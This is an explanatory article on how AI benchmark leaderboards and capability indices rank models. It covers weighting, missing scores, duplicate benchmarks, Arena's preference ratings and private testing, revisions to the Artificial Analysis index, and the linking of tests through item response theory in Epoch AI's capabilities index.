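Models with nearly equal benchmark totals can also differ greatly on particular skills. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied how 1,348 models from the same leaderboard answered 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions. Two of the models, versions of Llama 3 called OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven questions. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects. Their overall ranking is of little use to someone who needs one of those skills.

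Some of the differences depended on which letter was the correct answer. Of two Mistral models with similar totals, one scored about 30 points higher on a set of questions about humorous names when the correct option was A, and the other scored about 35 points higher when it was C. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score, removed that contribution, and ranked the models again. Two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions moved hundreds of places in opposite directions.

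The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, since questions with different correct answers may also differ in content. But the pattern was stronger when evaluators scored the option's letter than when they scored its text, so at least part of it seems to come from the test format. The size of the moves also shows how close together the scores are on a long leaderboard, where a small change in score can move a model past hundreds of others.

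### Weights, missing scores and duplicates

Most leaderboards combine several benchmarks, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. If model A leads by 10 points in mathematics and model B leads by 10 points in coding, the model that leads in the more heavily weighted subject ranks higher. Weighting every benchmark equally is also a choice, because subjects with more benchmarks then count more.

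Missing scores can also distort rankings based on averages. Suppose one model scores 92% on an easy test and 45% on a hard one, for an average of 68.5%. A weaker model whose developer reports only an 88% score on the easy test has an average of 88%, so it appears to be far ahead. Evaluators can reduce this distortion by fitting a curve for each benchmark that accounts for its difficulty.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores filled only 10.3% of the table of configurations and benchmarks. To test how much duplicate benchmarks affect rankings, they added four exact copies of one benchmark to the table and ranked the models again, repeating this for eight benchmarks. The copies contained no new information, so ideally the rankings would not have changed.

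| Method of combining scores | Average change in rank after adding four copies |
|---|---|
| Plain average of standardised scores | 5.91 places |
| Difficulty curves, equal weights | 1.95 |
| Difficulty curves, less weight for similar benchmarks | 0.63 |

The last method, the paper's own, compares the benchmarks' written descriptions and gives less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions are similar to many others, so five identical listings together count as one. It did not remove the problem entirely, and in the worst case a model still moved 44 places.

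Splitting the weight among copies also backfired when few models had scores for the copies. If five identical listings each carry a fifth of the weight and a model has a score on only one of them, that skill counts for a fifth of what it should for that model. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had scores for the copies, the average shift was 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 under equal weights. Lin and Lin reduced the shift to 0.15 by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks that have scores for that model.

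Unlike exact copies, real near-duplicates contain some new information. In one realistic case, outside evaluators had re-run 13 of the benchmarks. Adding their results raised those 13 benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% under the corrected method.

A ranking that resists duplicates is not necessarily more accurate. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks and checked how well each overall ranking predicted the order of models on them. Their original weighting did no better than equal weights, within the margin of error. But replacing a selected set of ten benchmarks with the full pool raised the average correlation with the hidden rankings from 0.804 to 0.839. In a broader sample the gain was 0.036, but it fell to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after they excluded 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences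 in test procedure. A larger pool is probably better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain while developers run the tests in different ways.

### Diversity and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the models' scores across tasks, and others average their ranks. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that no reasonable way of combining ranks can always keep the order of two models independent of which other models are included.

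When a leaderboard orders models by average rank, adding a model can reverse the order of two others, even if their answers haven't changed. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. A third model, C, is then added, and it comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two. C is last overall with an average rank of 2.6, but A's average becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads.

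Averaging scores avoids this reversal, but it gives more weight to a task on which scores range over 60 points than to one on which they range over 5. Widening or narrowing the spread of scores on one task can therefore change the overall order. Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that average ranks. The more the order of the models differed from task to task, the more sensitive a benchmark's overall ranking was to irrelevant changes.

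If every task ranks the models in the same order, changing the weights cannot alter the overall ranking, but a single task would have produced the same ranking. Tasks that disagree add information, but they also make the overall ranking depend on how someone weights them. A stable ranking may therefore mean only that the tasks are alike. Some disagreement may be avoidable, since giving models equal practice made their rankings on different benchmarks agree much more closely. Where the disagreement reflects real differences in skill, separate rankings are more useful than a single one.

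### What separates models on a large leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues measured how much each of several sources contributed to the variation in Open LLM Leaderboard scores, using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks.

| Source | Share of variance in scores |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor (who submitted the model) | about 9% |
| Architecture (the model's basic design) | 4% |
| Deployment type (such as chat tuning) | 2% |
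| Combinations of these | 27% |
| Unexplained | 15% |

The largest share reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. It cannot affect the order of models tested on the same benchmarks, but it can greatly distort that order when scores are missing. The contributor's share is more relevant to rankings. It includes differences in training data, tuning and computing power that the leaderboard does not record. For someone choosing a model to use, these differences may be part of what makes a model good. They are noise only for someone comparing architectures, and a leaderboard cannot show which architecture is better without adjusting for them.

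Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that accounted for these influences. The overall order was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the models in the top 1% remained in that group, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

The displaced leaders were not necessarily overrated. The new ranking measures general ability, while the old one averaged six tests, and a model could fall because it was especially good at one of them or because its contributor trained it well. The change in ranking does suggest that "in the top tenth" is a much safer claim than "first". Many entries on this leaderboard were modified or merged versions of a few base models, which partly explains why scores near the top are close together. A ranking of a dozen separately trained models may be more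 stable.

### Rankings by preference

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, does without an answer key. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength. On the scale known from chess as Elo, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

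where *R* is the rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating such as 1,800 means nothing without a reference point. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses the same kind of rating for some of its benchmarks, with AI models as judges. On GDPval-AA, its test of office work, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,932 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and about 1,723 on 1 September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The company had introduced a second version of the test in between, with new judges and the rating of human experts set at 1,000, so the lower rating doesn't show that the model got worse.

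The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough to predict how models will do against each other. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No set of ratings can reproduce those results. The three models tie if all pairs meet equally often, but A will rate higher if it mostly meets B than if it mostly meets C. When models have strengths and weaknesses that suit them to particular opponents, their ratings therefore depend on which opponents they face and how often.

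Arena's rankings also depend on who votes. People who ask for jokes and people who ask for legal advice may prefer different models, and a voter can prefer a confident answer that is wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that on 7 July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led both Arena's text ranking and all eight of Artificial Analysis's specialised indices. OpenAI came tenth in Arena's text ranking, although its GPT-5.5 was second on two of the indices. Both results can be right, because Arena measures what visitors like and the indices measure how well models do set tasks.

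*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large developers. Arena let some of them test several unreleased versions of a model privately and make only the best one public. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would typically have scored about two standard errors above its true rating.

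The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make. In the paper's experiments, adding Arena data to the training mix improved results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. But a language model judged the answers on that test, so the figure does not show how much human votes would change.

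Arena replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that developers who chose to submit fewer versions were not being treated unfairly. It said it made no sense to list scores for models that the public could not use, but it agreed to change how it selects models for comparison.

An open policy addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem, because the best of 27 scores is biased upwards even if everybody may submit 27 models. Votes cast after the release can correct the part of that bias that was due to luck, if they outweigh the earlier votes. They will not remove the advantage of a version that a developer selected because Arena's visitors liked it, which is real on Arena but may not exist elsewhere.

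### When the contents of an index change

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, and it changes often. It kept the same name and 100-point scale from version 3.0, in September 2025, to version 5.0, in October 2026. Over that period, Artificial Analysis dropped or replaced every test in version 3.0, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

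In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced three of the older tests with harder ones and changed the weights. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. After a smaller update in August to one of the tests and the models that grade answers, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores overall and a largely unchanged order of models.

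Revising a ranking can change the order of the models, as happened in September. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Artificial Analysis as scoring it at 61, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Version 4.2 of the ranking came out the next day and put Astra 4 points ahead of Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that by 9 September, under version 4.3, Astra had tied with Fable 5.1 for first place and led Sol by 6 points. Astra also led Muse Spark 1.3 by 5 points.

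| Model (highest effort setting) | Version 4.1.1, early September | Version 4.3, later in September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

No fixed number of points converts old scores to new ones, because Fable 5.1 scored 13 points lower on the new version and Astra scored 8 points lower.

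A large part of Astra's new lead over Sol came from one test. Version 4.3 introduced Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis reports 59.1% for Astra and 39.9% for Sol. The test has a weight of 10%, so that difference adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead on the index. Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% on the same test but did better than Astra on two others, AA-Briefcase (office projects) and SciCode (scientific programming). Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place, but different weights would have put one of them ahead.

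The company had good reasons for the revisions. In version 4.2, it removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make it harder for developers to train for them. Keeping the old tests would have made scores easier to compare over time, but the index would have become steadily worse at separating the best models from one another. A buyer choosing between current models is probably better off with the revised version.

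Comparing scores or gaps from different versions of an index can be misleading. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that the best open model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 of the index and 12 behind in version 5. The article attributes the wider gap to the removal of public tests for which developers had been optimising their models. That may be right, but version 5 also introduced different and harder tasks, and nobody can tell from the totals how much each change contributed. The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, when its developer had promised to publish its weights but had not yet done so. The best models with published weights were 26 points behind.

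A revised index can still support comparisons over time if the evaluator runs the old models on the new tests, but this is expensive and some old models are no longer available. Until November 2026, the website Globaia used the Intelligence Index to chart progress since 2023. It then switched to Epoch AI's index because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for long-term comparisons, which its *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability across its tests.

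## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

A single test can track AI progress for only a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better, and that o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Comparing models as far apart as GPT and o3 requires putting easy and hard tests on one scale. Testing experts call this linking, and schools have done it for about a century. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies similar methods to AI.

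### How examiners link school tests

A school exam needs new questions every year. If the average score rises from 50 to 55, this year's pupils may be better, or this year's questions may be easier. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several ways to tell these explanations apart.

Examiners can give both versions of the exam, called forms, to the same people, so that a difference in scores comes from the forms and not from who took them. Half the people often take the forms in the opposite order, because the first form can tire them or give them practice for the second. Examiners can also split a large group at random, which makes the halves about equally able, and give each half a different form.

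If the groups may differ in ability, like pupils from two successive years, the forms can share some items. Suppose pupils in both years average 12 out of 20 on the shared items, but the average total rises from 50 to 55. Then the two groups are probably about equally able, and the new form is easier. The SAT, the American college admissions test, began using shared items this way in 1941.

Once examiners know how one population would do on both forms, they can convert scores. The simplest method lines up the averages and the spreads:

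$$y = m_Y + \frac{s_Y}{s_X}(x - m_X)$$

Here *x* is a score on form X, *y* is the matching score on form Y, and *m* and *s* are each form's average and standard deviation. If X has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and Y has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 12, then 70 on X matches 62 on Y. Converting 62 back to X gives 70.

Predicting a person's score on Y is different from converting their score on X. If the two forms have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for somebody with 70 on X is 59.6, which is lower than the converted score because part of a high score is usually luck or a skill that only X tests. Predicting X from 59.6 on Y then gives 66.4 instead of the original 70, so predictions can't be reversed the way conversions can.

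### The conditions for equating

Equating is the strictest kind of linking. Once two forms of a test are equated, a converted score from one can replace a score on the other for any purpose. Moses reserves the term for forms that a testing programme builds and administers in the same way and that differ in difficulty only by accident. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) uses five conditions for equating, and AI benchmarks fail most of them.

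Both tests must measure the same ability. The ECI combines benchmarks that clearly do not, since they cover mathematics, programming, chess puzzles, story writing and working out where a photograph was taken. Two versions of one benchmark, such as the old and new FrontierMath, come much closer to meeting this requirement.

The tests must also be equally reliable. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is about 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, and about 0.4 points on MMLU, which has about 16,000. Equal reliability is the most disputed condition. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* notes that the testing theorist Frederic Lord left it out, and considers it more of a convenience than a requirement.

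Symmetry requires that converting a score from one test to the other and back gives the original score. AI benchmarks can meet this condition as long as scores are well away from 0% and 100%. At the extremes, many different levels of ability produce the same score.

It should also make no difference to test-takers which form they get. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) treats this as a guiding principle for school tests rather than a strict requirement. AI developers are far from indifferent to which benchmark is used, as their choice of scores to announce suggests. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general level predicts, and worse on GeoBench, the photograph test, so Anthropic would benefit if its models were judged on SWE-bench Verified.

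Finally, the link must be the same in every population. Dorans and Holland measure how much the link differs between subgroups. An early table of ECI values from Epoch AI suggests that the link between GSM8K and general capability changed over time. Falcon-180B, from September 2023, has an ECI of 114.0 and solved 54% of the GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, has an ECI of 115.6 and solved 82%. Between two Llama 2 models in the same table, GSM8K scores rose by about 3 percentage points for each ECI point. At that rate, the difference in ECI would explain only about 5 of the 28 points between Falcon and Llama 3.1. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it fits the finding of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that newer models had been trained on tasks like those in GSM8K.

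Links between AI benchmarks therefore usually do not qualify as equating. They can still put scores on comparable scales, but the result depends on which models and benchmarks are used to make the link.

Unlike a person, a model doesn't get tired or remember the first test when it takes a second, so evaluators can give both to the same models in any order. The ECI links benchmarks through the models they have in common, because different benchmarks rarely share items.

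### A curve for each benchmark

The ECI adapts item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. All of its common versions use the logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives 50% at 0, about 73% at 1 and about 88% at 2. In the simplest version, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is σ(θ − *b*), where θ is ability and *b* is difficulty. A second version adds a number for how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and a third adds the chance of guessing correctly.

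*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the second version to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are similarly difficult.

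According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4 in the current index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models in that range, but its scores approach 100% at a lower ECI.

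The paper's data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. To ensure enough overlap, it left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation did not use release dates or the amount of computing that went into each model, yet the estimated capabilities of the leading models rose fairly steadily over time.

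### Choosing the zero and the unit

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. As with Arena's ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged.

The paper settled both by convention. It gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models do the job that ice and steam do for a thermometer:

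$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

With the paper's figures, this puts GPT-4 at about 125, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's early table. It puts the paper's zero at about 87. A score of zero on either scale does not mean that a model has no capability.

The distance between the two anchor models is an estimate that changes with the data. Epoch AI's published intervals don't show this uncertainty for the anchors, whose scores are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to the anchors. In a table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5, one of the anchors, has an ECI of exactly 150 with no interval, and Claude Opus 4.5 is practically tied with it at 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6.

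A new calculation can also change the values of models that have not themselves changed. OpenAI's o3, at high effort, was 5.4 points behind GPT-5 in the early table and 3.2 points behind in the later one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that all the values are estimated together, so new scores for some models can shift the values of others. It adds that Epoch AI may revisit the two anchors.

Epoch AI says the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which include MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande. For each model and benchmark, it uses the highest score from any effort setting or hosting company. This limits the effect of a faulty host on the scores, but a model run at many settings has more chances to score high by luck.

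### Two models that never took the same test

An example shows how the method joins tests and how errors spread. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model has taken only the easy test and scored 50%, while a new model has taken only the hard test and scored 73%. A third model connects the two tests because it has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.

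The bridging model's score of 88% on the easy test puts it 2 units above that test, and its 27% on the hard test puts it 1 unit below that one, so the hard test is at 3. The old model is at 0 and the new model is 1 unit above the hard test, at 4. The two models are therefore 4 units apart, even though they have no test in common.

Now suppose evaluators had run the bridging model on the hard test with a poor scaffold, and it had scored only 12%. The hard test would appear to lie at 4 and the new model at 5. The measured gap between the old and new models would grow by a quarter, even though neither model's test score had changed.

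| Change to the example | Difficulty of the hard test | Gap between old and new models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| A poor scaffold cuts the bridging model's hard score to 12% | 4 | 5 |
| The bridging model scores 73% on the easy test instead of 88% | 2 | 3 |
| The hard test has a slope of 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

The third row covers the case where some of the easy test's questions leaked. If the bridging model would have scored 73% without the leak, the true gap is 3, and contamination has inflated it to 4. A poor scaffold on a new test and contamination on an old one therefore both inflate the gap. The last row shows how much the result depends on the slope, which can't be estimated from a single bridging model.

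Real data contain many bridging models, and their independent errors partly cancel out, but the errors they share do not. If most of them were trained specifically for an old test before being tested on a newer one, the newer test will look too hard, and every model placed on the scale by its score on that test will look too capable.

Older benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K are vulnerable to this because newer models seem to have been trained for them. The oldest benchmarks are also rarely run on newer models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found that its data had no results on eight old question-answering benchmarks for any model released after mid-2024. Comparing models from 2023 and 2026 may therefore require several links in a row, and the errors in those links can add up.

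*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs that developers' efforts to do well on particular benchmarks had distorted the scale. It compared nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported with ten that they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is roughly a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's estimated rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring about recent benchmarks, but the comparison included only those from 2024 onwards, so it left out older benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K.

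The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out models from before 2023 because data are scarce. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that including them would have shown how well the method works when a whole generation of tests saturates.

### One number for many skills

The equation gives each model a single number for capability, so two models with the same ECI should get the same score on any given benchmark, apart from noise. In Epoch AI's early table, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking all have an ECI of almost exactly 138. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, they scored 56%, 53% and 36%.

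Some of these differences follow a pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of scores, called components, that account for most of the variation between models. The first component was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because a model with a high value is good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were.

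The first component is still useful despite the second, just as a pupil's average mark is informative even though pupils have different strengths. But because of Claudiness, the ranking of models from different developers depends partly on which benchmarks are included. Adding ten coding tests to the index would probably raise Claude models in the ranking, and adding ten vision tests would lower them.

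Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for the first two, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the tests in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These indices can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

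*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each test-taker on four abilities, which it calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Each benchmark draws on these abilities in different proportions. The study also includes people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale fits people badly because most of them score near 100% on ARC-AGI and near the level of guessing on GPQA, while many models do the reverse.

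The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one ability. Part of this advantage may come from the human results, which a single scale could not fit well, so the gain for AI models alone could be smaller. The four abilities are also hard to estimate, because only 6% of the possible scores exist and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the study added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

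### How well one number predicts

The best argument for a single scale is that it predicts most scores fairly well despite these problems. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the fitted curves explained about 86% of the variation in scores. When the calculation was repeated 100 times, leaving out random groups of benchmarks, the estimated rate of improvement was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the runs, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Changing the benchmark that sets the scale's zero and unit also made little difference.

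The 86% sounds more precise than it is because the data include very weak and very strong models, which almost any sensible scale would separate. The remaining error is typically about 10 percentage points on a benchmark score. That is small compared with several years of progress but large compared with the gap between two leading models released in the same month.

A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted left-out scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, so good predictions do not prove that the curve has the right shape. Both shapes put models in the same order on any one benchmark, but they can give different distances between the models.

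### Averages instead of answers

Item response theory normally uses a test-taker's answer to each question. The Rosetta Stone model and the ECI use only each AI model's average score on each benchmark, because results for individual questions are often not public. They can therefore include far more benchmarks, but their results depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks.

If Epoch AI split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both in its index, those questions would count about twice as much, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. Duplicate tests distort leaderboards in a similar way. Epoch AI avoids the most obvious double counting by using only the newer FrontierMath score when a model has taken both versions. But it counts FrontierMath's hardest tier separately from the other three, and it counts ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as two benchmarks.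 The parts differ in difficulty, which is a good reason to separate them, but doing so also affects the weights.

An average score can also hide a mix of questions that doesn't fit a single S-curve. Suppose half of a test's questions have a difficulty of −4 and the other half +4, all with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of −2 would score about 44% and one at +2 about 56%, because both can do most of the easy half and little of the hard half. A model at +6 would score 94%, but a single S-curve drawn through the first two scores would predict only 67%. With only the averages, the third model's score could look like a sudden jump in ability, but results for each question would show the two groups.

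### Tests that are new or faulty

The scale is least certain at its upper end, where the newest benchmarks are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the scale probably overestimates their difficulty, because most of the models tested on them score close to zero, where the curve is almost flat. With a slope of 1, a score of 4% places a model 3.2 units below the benchmark, and a score of 2% places it 3.9 units below. On a 50-question test, those two scores differ by one correct answer. The estimates improve once some models score near the middle of the curve.

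Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule protects the estimates for models more than those for benchmarks, because Epoch AI still uses all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near zero.

Faulty questions can also make a test look harder than it is. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version at 43%, so it treats 57% as the highest possible score. A raw score of 40% then becomes about 70%. With a slope of 1, this correction would move a model from 0.4 units below the benchmark to almost 0.9 above it. Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment for guessing, which turns 62.5% on a test with four options per question into 50%. Both corrections are clearly better than none, but the correction for faulty questions works only for faults that somebody has found.

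### Questions that change in difficulty

All these methods assume that a test is equally hard for everyone. In item response theory, this is called item invariance. Two test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever group they belong to. An item that fails this condition gives one group an advantage unrelated to the ability the test should measure.

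In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this assumption with translated benchmarks. They gave MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, to 102 language models, and a version of MMLU in seven languages to 103. Some languages are harder for models overall, so they first lined up each language with English, using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then checked whether each of the other items was still easier or harder than in English.

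Translating the questions changed the difficulty of many of them. On average, 48% of the MGSM items and 32% of the MMLU items shifted significantly in difficulty. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive to translation.

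Contamination breaks item invariance too. If a new model has memorised the solution to a programming problem, the problem is easy for that model but may be hard for an equally capable model that was not trained on it, so no single difficulty estimate is right for both.

Invariance does not have to be perfect. Duolingo continually adds questions to its language exam, the Duolingo English Test. It estimates the questions' difficulty every quarter and links the quarters through shared questions. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a link needs the shared questions to be stable only as a group. Its method discards the questions whose difficulty has changed most and limits the influence of other outliers. When the method was applied to four quarters with tens of thousands of questions each, the linked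 difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data.

That approach works for Duolingo because it has the answer to every question. Researchers can't tell from a benchmark average whether models have improved on most questions or a few dozen questions have leaked. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, therefore call on evaluators to publish results for individual questions, and have started a public collection called OpenEval. With such data, researchers could find questions that suddenly become easy, as well as questions that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones, which usually means the question is flawed.

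Results for individual questions can also make tests shorter and more accurate. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 102 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in six benchmarks. They then gave each new model the questions that would reveal most about its ability, so a weak model got easier questions than a strong one. They checked the ability estimates from one benchmark by using them to predict models' ranks on another that tests similar skills. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted ranks were off by about 10 places on average, compared with 20 for an existing method that used the same number of questions.

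Hofmann and colleagues also tried putting all six benchmarks on one scale, and tried statistical models that assume several abilities. Both gave worse results than a separate scale for each benchmark. They wanted to track models during training, and separate scales are enough for that. Comparing models that share no benchmark still requires a link between the scales, and better data on each question would make faults in that link easier to find.

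## Whether the size of a score difference means anything

A latent scale such as the ECI puts models from different years on one line. Judging whether AI progress has slowed down, held steady or doubled in speed means comparing distances along that line. This requires an interval scale, on which a one-point difference represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale.

Suppose the best model's level is 0 in one year, 1 in the next and 3 in the year after that. The gains are 1 and then 2, so the pace has doubled. Now somebody replaces every level *x* with log₂(1 + *x*). The levels become 0, 1 and 2. The models are still in the same order, but the acceleration is gone. Other formulas that preserve the order give other answers:

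| Scale | Levels | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | doubled |
| log₂(1 + *x*) | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| √*x* | 0, 1, 1.73 | 1 | 0.73 | fell by about a quarter |
| *x*² | 0, 1, 9 | 1 | 8 | rose eightfold |

Someone who knows only the order of the models has no way to choose between these rows.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every current measure of AI has this problem. The argument has four steps:

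1. Scores show, at least roughly, which of two models is better.
2. The distances on a latent scale come from a curve that the makers of the scale assumed.
3. People design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the instrument changes along with the models.
4. An apparent acceleration may therefore lie in the measure and not in the models.

Lewis separates two links, one from the score to the ability that the test measures and another from that ability to what people care about. Scores can put people in the right order even when these links are loose. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. The size of a difference is meaningful only if both links are almost exact, as they are in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half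 as fast. The evidence on rankings supports using scores to order models when the gaps are large, but it is weaker for models near the top of a leaderboard or models with different strengths.

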